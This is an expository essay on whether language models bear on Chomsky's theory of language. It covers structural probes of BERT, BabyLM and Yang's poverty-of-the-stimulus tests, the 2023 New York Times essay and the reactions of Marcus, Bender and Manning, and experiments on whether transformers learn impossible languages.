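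Manning called structure a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data and at a higher level of abstraction. Language is recursive (phrases contain other phrases), so he thought networks for language should be recursive too. He complained that huge datasets and computing budgets had "perverted the field" of computational linguistics, since they rewarded inefficient systems that learned only superficially. He wanted designers to provide "primitives and scaffolding" and let the system learn the rest, not to return to hand-written Chomskyan grammars. He admitted that choosing the right structure is hard, and the record of recursive networks was mixed.

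LeCun called structure a "necessary evil". He argued that any built-in assumption will be wrong for some of the data, and guessed that even his convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years. In his view, a network without the constraints would do just as well but take longer to train. He pointed out that the brain learns to detect edges without a convolutional design. Both he and Manning wanted machines that learn without labelled examples. Manning thought built-in structure would make this possible, whereas LeCun thought such learning would make the structure unnecessary.

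So in 2018 Manning, a leading critic of Chomsky's methods, was arguing for more innate structure. This doesn't make him a nativist about children, because a network designed to handle phrases within phrases has far less built into it than universal grammar is supposed to contain. But it shows that his case for probability depended little on the assumption that learners start as blank slates.

### Looking for trees inside a network

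In 2019 John Hewitt and Manning examined networks with no recursive design, such as BERT, which Google had trained to fill in missing words. In "The boy who likes trains sleeps", "trains" and "sleeps" are neighbors, but the subject of "sleeps" is "boy". Linguists show this with a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In the tree, "sleeps" is one step from "boy" and three steps from "trains". Hewitt and Manning asked whether BERT's internal states contained these distances.

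BERT represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that also depends on the rest of the sentence. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe multiplies the vectors by a matrix B and measures how far apart the results are:

d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors for two words. Training adjusts B, a single matrix used for all sentences, so that the squared distance comes as close as possible to the number of steps between the words in the tree. The distance is squared because, if each step in the tree is a move of length one at right angles to the others, Pythagoras' theorem makes the squared distance equal to the number of steps.

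To recover a tree, one connects all the words by the links with the smallest total distance. The usual score is the share of correct links recovered, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) explains. Hewitt and Manning concluded that BERT's vectors encode much of the tree. In 2020, Manning and several co-authors argued more broadly in the journal PNAS that networks learn a good deal of sentence structure from raw text.

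But the probe learns from correct trees, so the structure it finds could come from that training. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes probes as differing from ordinary parsers, programs that work out sentence structure, mainly in what the researcher intends.

The design of the probe limits this worry. It takes only two vectors at a time and applies the same calculation to every sentence. If "trains" and "sleeps" each had a fixed vector, the probe would put them the same distance apart in every sentence, though their distance in the tree varies. Whatever it gets right about a particular sentence must therefore already be in BERT's vectors. The probe may still use information about meaning, since anyone can guess that "dog" goes with "barks" without knowing any grammar. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that BERT uses the tree when it predicts words.

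### From networks to children

In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that large language models refute Chomsky's approach to language, because they learn grammar without innate grammatical knowledge. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied that children need far less data. Developers train current models on trillions of words, while a child has heard tens of millions at most by age five. A model's success shows that those trillions of words contain the information needed to learn grammar, but the poverty of the stimulus is a claim about the much smaller number of words a child hears.

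The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests this directly. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score about 50%. Individual people score close to 90%, and the majority verdict of 20 people scored 96%.

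*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the results of the first three rounds and some related studies. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. These scores are much higher than one might have expected from Gold's theorem, though still below human level.

The competition doesn't imitate childhood very closely. Only about a tenth of the training text for GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, was speech to children. Models also read the same text repeatedly, while children hear each sentence once. For the 2025 round, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report a new limit of ten passes, which still allows a billion words of exposure in the larger track. No entry in that track beat GPT-BERT, which the organizers had retrained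 under the new limit. On a combined score for language tasks, which also covers things like world knowledge, the winning entry got 58.4 and the best version of GPT-BERT got 63.0.

BLiMP mostly tests common constructions, but the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about rare ones. Yang and colleagues therefore built a test from four of the standard examples: the question rule that Chomsky made famous ("Is the man who is here tall?"), the contraction "wanna", the "island" constraints that rule out questions like "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", and the "binding" rules that determine whom words like "herself" can refer to. They trained small networks mainly on transcribed speech and removed the sentences that directly demonstrate the question and binding rules, to see whether the networks could learn those rules from other evidence.

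| Percentage correct (guessing gives 50) | Network, 10 million words | Network, 50 million words | Five-word model, 50 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 61.4 |
| Questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 56.9 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 43.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 74.6 |

The networks in the table are transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. The five-word model predicts each word from the four before it. Yang and colleagues stress that the transformers did better than chance on all four phenomena after training on only 10 million words, and they take this as evidence against the claim that innate syntax is the only route to grammar.

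For islands and binding this seems fair, but the result for questions is much weaker. The five-word model can't represent a rule about sentence structure in general, but it does slightly better than the transformer. A score of 55% is therefore weak evidence about whether a network has learned the rule. More data didn't help. With 100 million words and the direct examples left in, the transformer got 51.9%, no better than guessing. Children follow the correct rule consistently from about age four and a half.

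Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models have neither refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor shown that universal grammar is necessary. The second conclusion seems right, because the failure of one kind of learner doesn't show that every learner without innate grammar would fail. Some networks also seem able to learn the question rule. GPT-5.4, a commercial model, scored over 90% on every part of Yang and colleagues' test, though with vastly more training.

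Yang and colleagues also tried giving their networks learning biases, roughly as Manning had recommended to LeCun. They trained some first on an artificial language of nested brackets, guided the attention of others with sentence trees, and made others focus on recent words early in training, to mimic a child's short memory. These biases improved the networks' grammar in general. On the four phenomena, they helped only in some cases and didn't consistently close the gap with children.

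## Chomsky's 2023 essay on ChatGPT and Manning's reaction

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the old argument about statistics and language soon reached a general audience. On March 8, 2023, the *New York Times* published *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay by Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, a director of artificial intelligence at a technology company. They grant that programs like ChatGPT are useful for narrow tasks such as helping programmers, but say that the programs use language very differently from people and call the resulting defects "ineradicable".

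### The argument of the essay

Chomsky and his co-authors rely partly on the familiar argument that children need far less data than the models. They credit this to an innate "operating system" that works nothing like a machine learning program.

They also argue that machine learning can't explain anything. You can describe an apple falling when you let go of it, or predict that it will fall. To explain the fall, you have to say what would happen in other cases and why. Any such object would fall because of gravity, and the apple wouldn't have fallen without it. On their account, ChatGPT only describes and predicts, so it has no grasp of what is impossible.

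They apply this to language itself. Universal grammar limits which languages people can learn, but these programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language is an artificial one whose rules no human language is thought to follow, such as a rule that reverses or counts words. (The rest of the essay is mostly about ChatGPT's refusal to take moral positions, which has little to do with grammar.)

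The essay also takes up Chomsky's old complaint about probability. It quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists look for powerful and improbable theories, not highly probable ones. Popper meant that a bold theory rules out a lot and so can easily turn out to be wrong. But this is no objection to theories that contain probabilities. A grammar that only allows both actives and passives is compatible with any proportion of passives. A grammar that also predicts how often speakers choose the passive can fail in more ways, so it is bolder by Popper's standard.

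Little in the essay counts against Manning's 2002 proposal, which was to describe what speakers know by attaching probabilities to explicit structures, such as trees. ChatGPT is a product that was never meant to describe English. The essay's claims are about the mind and explanation, so a linguist could accept all of them and still think that grammars should be tested against usage data.

### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

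The essay makes one specific prediction about syntax, which is that a statistical program will misinterpret "John is too stubborn to talk to". The sentence means that other people can't reason with John, whereas in "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John is the one who won't talk. Chomsky and colleagues expect the error because removing "an apple" from "John ate an apple" leaves a sentence that means John ate something or other. By analogy, the program might interpret the sentence without "Bill" to mean that John is too stubborn to talk to someone or other.

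They say the program may make this mistake because it can't explain the rules of English syntax. This is an odd reason, since most English speakers can't explain them either. Chomsky himself holds that children learn the rules unconsciously. Being unable to state a rule is therefore poor evidence that a speaker or a program doesn't follow it.

Early versions of ChatGPT did struggle with such sentences. A few days after the essay appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended it in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, where a reader commented that ChatGPT often got these sentences wrong. When the reader asked about "Sam is too sick to talk to", ChatGPT answered that it wasn't clear who was talking to whom, although it also said that someone wanted to talk to Sam. This error differs somewhat from the one the essay predicted.

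*The Curious Case of Control* (2022) describes a more systematic test of older models on a related problem. In "Ann told Bob to leave", Bob is the one who should leave, but in "Ann promised Bob to leave", it's Ann. In 1969 the linguist Carol Chomsky, Noam's wife, found that children aged 5 to 10 regularly treat "promised" like "told". Sentences of the "told" kind are also far more common, so the researchers expected the models to make the same mistake as the children. Instead, most of the models treated "told" like "promised". Predicting a model's errors from what is frequent or superficially similar, as the essay does, therefore seems unreliable.

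These results are now out of date. GPT-5.4's high scores on Yang and colleagues' test are more relevant, because "wanna" and the island constraints also involve a phrase missing from its usual place. The scores make it hard to maintain that statistical models cannot in principle handle such sentences.

Gašper Beguš and Maksymilian Dąbkowski of Berkeley and Ryan Rhodes of Rutgers also tested whether a number of language models could analyze syntax explicitly. *For the First Time, AI Analyzes Language as Well as a Human Expert* (Nadis, 2025) presents their work as a challenge to the essay. The work does challenge the essay's claims about the limits of such programs, but it has less bearing on children, who don't have linguistics textbooks in their input.

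### The reactions of Marcus, Bender and Manning

Marcus conceded that the essay was overwritten and needlessly inflammatory, relied on anecdotes, had little contact with the empirical literature and contained little that was new. He added that ChatGPT's answers varied so much that single examples proved little. But he thought Chomsky was right overall, because language models don't reliably understand the world and have taught us nothing about the human mind.

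His main argument is that correct behavior doesn't show what produced it. A broken clock is right twice a day, but nobody would credit it with "patches of understanding" of time. The machine learning researcher Geoffrey Hinton objected to drawing conclusions from errors. ChatGPT had said that the rear left side of a cat has four legs, and Hinton had heard the same answer from a young man with a learning disability who understood many other things. Marcus replied that psychologists study errors, and how well people generalize to new cases, because there are many ways to reach a right answer.

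Marcus's principle seems correct, and it is close to Charles Yang's point that a discrete system can produce graded behavior. But it also counts against the confident claim that language models *only* match patterns. To find out whether they do, researchers have to test them on controlled sentences or examine their internal states, as Hewitt and Manning did with BERT.

Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist known for describing language models as "stochastic parrots", rejected the essay for a different reason. *Uncle Noam got it wrong in New York* (2023) reproduces her posts of March 10, 2023, in which she wrote that the debate about innate universal grammar was "completely beside the point here". Marcus complained that she gave no argument for this and that she shared Chomsky's low opinion of the models.

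Her earlier work suggests what the argument might be. In 2020, according to Quanta Magazine's oral history of the field, she and Alexander Koller imagined a hyperintelligent octopus that observes the messages people send each other. The octopus learns to reproduce the patterns fluently but never understands what life on land is like. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. If they are right, a model with perfect grammar would still understand nothing, however it acquired that grammar.

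Manning disagrees with Bender about this. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a magazine profile of Bender published a week before the essay, contrasted the two, and their biggest disagreement was about meaning. Manning thinks a model can learn something about meaning from text alone, but not that text is necessarily enough. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Chris Manning*, a second-hand summary of his interviews and papers, he has said that fuller understanding may require active connections to the physical world.

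Manning also publicly criticized Chomsky's essay. A reader of Marcus's post who had followed the argument and sided with Chomsky listed "Christopher Manning's take" among the attacks, and described them all as "self-certain, hostile, smug" to varying degrees, but didn't explain Manning's reasons. Manning's statements about language models on other occasions are more informative, although he wasn't replying to the essay.

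### Manning's view of language models

Manning was already impressed by language models before ChatGPT. In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022), he called the previous decade's progress "dramatic and quite surprising", given that it came from simple computations repeated on a very large scale. He saw in models like GPT-3 the "first inklings of a more general form of artificial intelligence".

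In *The future of computational linguistics*, a Stanford Engineering podcast recorded after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, Manning says ChatGPT still came as "a shocking surprise". Until about 2017, he says, researchers used language models for low-level jobs, such as choosing the most likely next word in speech recognition. Nobody expected them to write whole stories or to be a route to understanding language.

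The success of these models supports Manning's older conviction that computers should learn language from examples, but not his view of how much built-in structure they would need. The models had none of the structure he had recommended to LeCun in 2018, and they learned from even more data than the systems he had complained about then.

In the podcast, Manning also discusses whether the models represent the world, which bears on the essay's complaint about explanation. He describes a story in which John is afraid to tell his wife certain facts about their mortgage but tells a friend. A recent model could answer questions about what the friend should do on meeting John's wife, and answering well requires keeping track of who knows what. Manning takes this as the beginning of a model of the world, though he also calls the models' grasp of the world "very poor".

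Manning comes fairly close to Chomsky on one point. He says that language models make things up because they always produce the most plausible continuation, and that they sound equally confident whether or not they have the facts. Chomsky and his colleagues likewise complain that ChatGPT produces both truths and falsehoods. But Chomsky thinks this can't be fixed, while Manning treats it as an engineering problem. He notes that if you show a model its own answer and ask how sure it is, it can often identify what it invented. A better design might use that information while writing the answer.

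Manning made the essay's point about data three years earlier, in a 2020 interview that Buteau summarizes, and he considered the ability to learn flexibly a key gap. Manning sees the contrast with children as a reason to look for better ways to learn, while Chomsky takes it as evidence for universal grammar.

Manning's most direct statement on innateness comes from a May 2024 interview. TWIML AI's *Language Understanding and LLMs with Christopher Manning* (2024) lists among its topics what language models could teach us about how people acquire language. In Buteau's summary, Manning argued that models which learn grammatical structure from data challenge strong claims that such structure must be fully innate, but he was cautious about comparing them with people. This goes further than his neutral position of 2002, but it is modest enough that someone who thinks much, but not all, of syntax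 is innate could agree.

### Can language models learn impossible languages?

Chomsky emailed Marcus moments after the defence appeared and put his objection more sharply than in the essay. He wrote that a physical theory contributes nothing to physics if it describes both things that happen and things that can't, without distinguishing between them. Language models, he argued, work as well or as badly for languages that humans can acquire as for those they can't acquire "except maybe as puzzles", so we learn nothing about language from them. He called this flaw "irremediable", because any improvement on real languages would be matched by an improvement on impossible ones.

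This is the most interesting argument in the exchange because it implies that a model with flawless English would be just as uninformative as ChatGPT. But it depends on the factual claim that the models learn both kinds of language equally well.

The evidence for that claim was a 2020 experiment by the computational linguist Jeff Mitchell and the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers. Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025) describes how they altered English text in three ways to create three impossible languages. For one, they cut each sentence at a random point and reversed the order of the words after the cut. They trained four identical networks, one on normal English and one on each altered version, and gave each a grammar test in its own language. The networks trained on impossible languages did nearly as well as the one trained on English.

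*Even deeper problems with neural network models of language* (Bever, Chomsky and colleagues, 2023) quotes a similar point from an article by Bowers and others, that networks lack the human biases that make natural languages easier to learn and unstructured ones harder. Bever and his co-authors dislike the term "biases" because it suggests that a list of built-in priors could make up for the poverty of the stimulus.

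But Mitchell and Bowers had used an older type of network. In 2023 Julie Kallini, a new graduate student at Stanford, decided to repeat the test with transformers. She worked with Christopher Potts, Isabel Papadimitriou, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald. Many of her fellow students expected Chomsky to be right, since they thought a transformer could learn anything.

The team made a dozen impossible languages out of English. The table shows some of their rules applied to "She runs to school with her brother".

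| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the words at random | her to She brother runs school with |
| Swap the second and third word in each group of three | She to runs school her with brother |
| Reverse the words after a random point | She runs to brother her with school |
| Reverse the whole sentence | brother her with school to runs She |
| "Word hop": replace the verb's ending with a marker four words later | She run to school with her ★ brother |

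Except for the random shuffle, each language carries the same information as English, in a technical sense, so a perfect predictor would predict them all equally well. The researchers trained a small transformer, modelled on GPT-2 from 2019, on each language and, at regular intervals during training, measured how well it predicted words.

The network trained on normal English learned much faster and ended up better than all the others except the one trained on word hop, which did about as well. That is unsurprising, because the position of one marker doesn't affect most predictions. When the team tested specifically for the marker, the network had much more trouble with it than with the normal verb ending. Word hop matters most for Chomsky's argument, because linguists have long used counting rules like this one as examples of rules that are simple to state but that no human language seems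 to use.

So these transformers did not learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". The two experiments don't flatly contradict each other, since they used different networks and tests. But Chomsky had said that the flaw was a matter of principle, and one clear exception is enough to refute a claim like that.

A more cautious version of Chomsky's argument survives. The transformers improved with training on every impossible language, even the random shuffle, where they could at least learn which words are common. They showed a preference, whereas Chomsky thinks humans have a limit. This is much like the way a soft constraint in English resembles a hard one in Lummi. How hard the human limit is remains uncertain, because it would be unethical to raise a child on a language like word hop to find out. The evidence for the limit is that no known language has such rules, but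 their absence might have other causes.

Kallini and her colleagues suggest such a cause when they explain many of their results by "information locality", the principle that words which help to predict each other should be close together. Swapping and shuffling words breaks up these groups. If a general-purpose network has trouble learning the resulting languages for this reason, people might too, and the absence of such languages would be weaker evidence for universal grammar. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because reversing a sentence keeps neighboring words together, and the network trained on reversed sentences still did worse than the one trained on English.

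Tim Hunter, a linguist at UCLA who is sympathetic to Chomsky, proposed a harder test. He would compare word hop with an artificial language that is more like real ones but that he suspects is harder for networks to learn. If he is right, networks learn word hop more easily than a language closer to human ones, and their trouble with word hop would be a poor guide to why people avoid counting rules. Quanta Magazine reported in January 2025 that Potts and his colleagues planned to include this comparison in their next study and to look for changes in network design that make impossible languages even harder to learn. If they find such changes, the result would count directly against Chomsky's prediction that the two abilities must improve together.

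### Are language models theories of language?

Chomsky's comparison with a bad physical theory assumes that a language model is supposed to be a theory. Some linguists have argued that language models are the best theory of language we have. But Stefan Müller of Humboldt University in Berlin concludes in *Large Language Models* (2025) that they are not linguistic theories at all, good or bad. He doesn't think the models refute Chomsky, but he thinks they make Chomsky's claims about innateness less plausible.

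This seems the better way to look at it. Kallini's team used the transformer as an experimental subject that they could train on any language they chose, not as an account of English. They learned by comparing the results, much as biologists learn from a mouse without regarding it as a theory of disease.

Two members of that team, Futrell and Mahowald, have since made the general case for such work in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2025). They reject the view that language models don't really learn language and would be uninformative about people even if they did. They also reject the view that the models' success makes linguistic theory unnecessary. Manning took a similar position in 2024. He thought that linguists could learn about grammar from what the models had picked up, provided they were careful about drawing conclusions about people.
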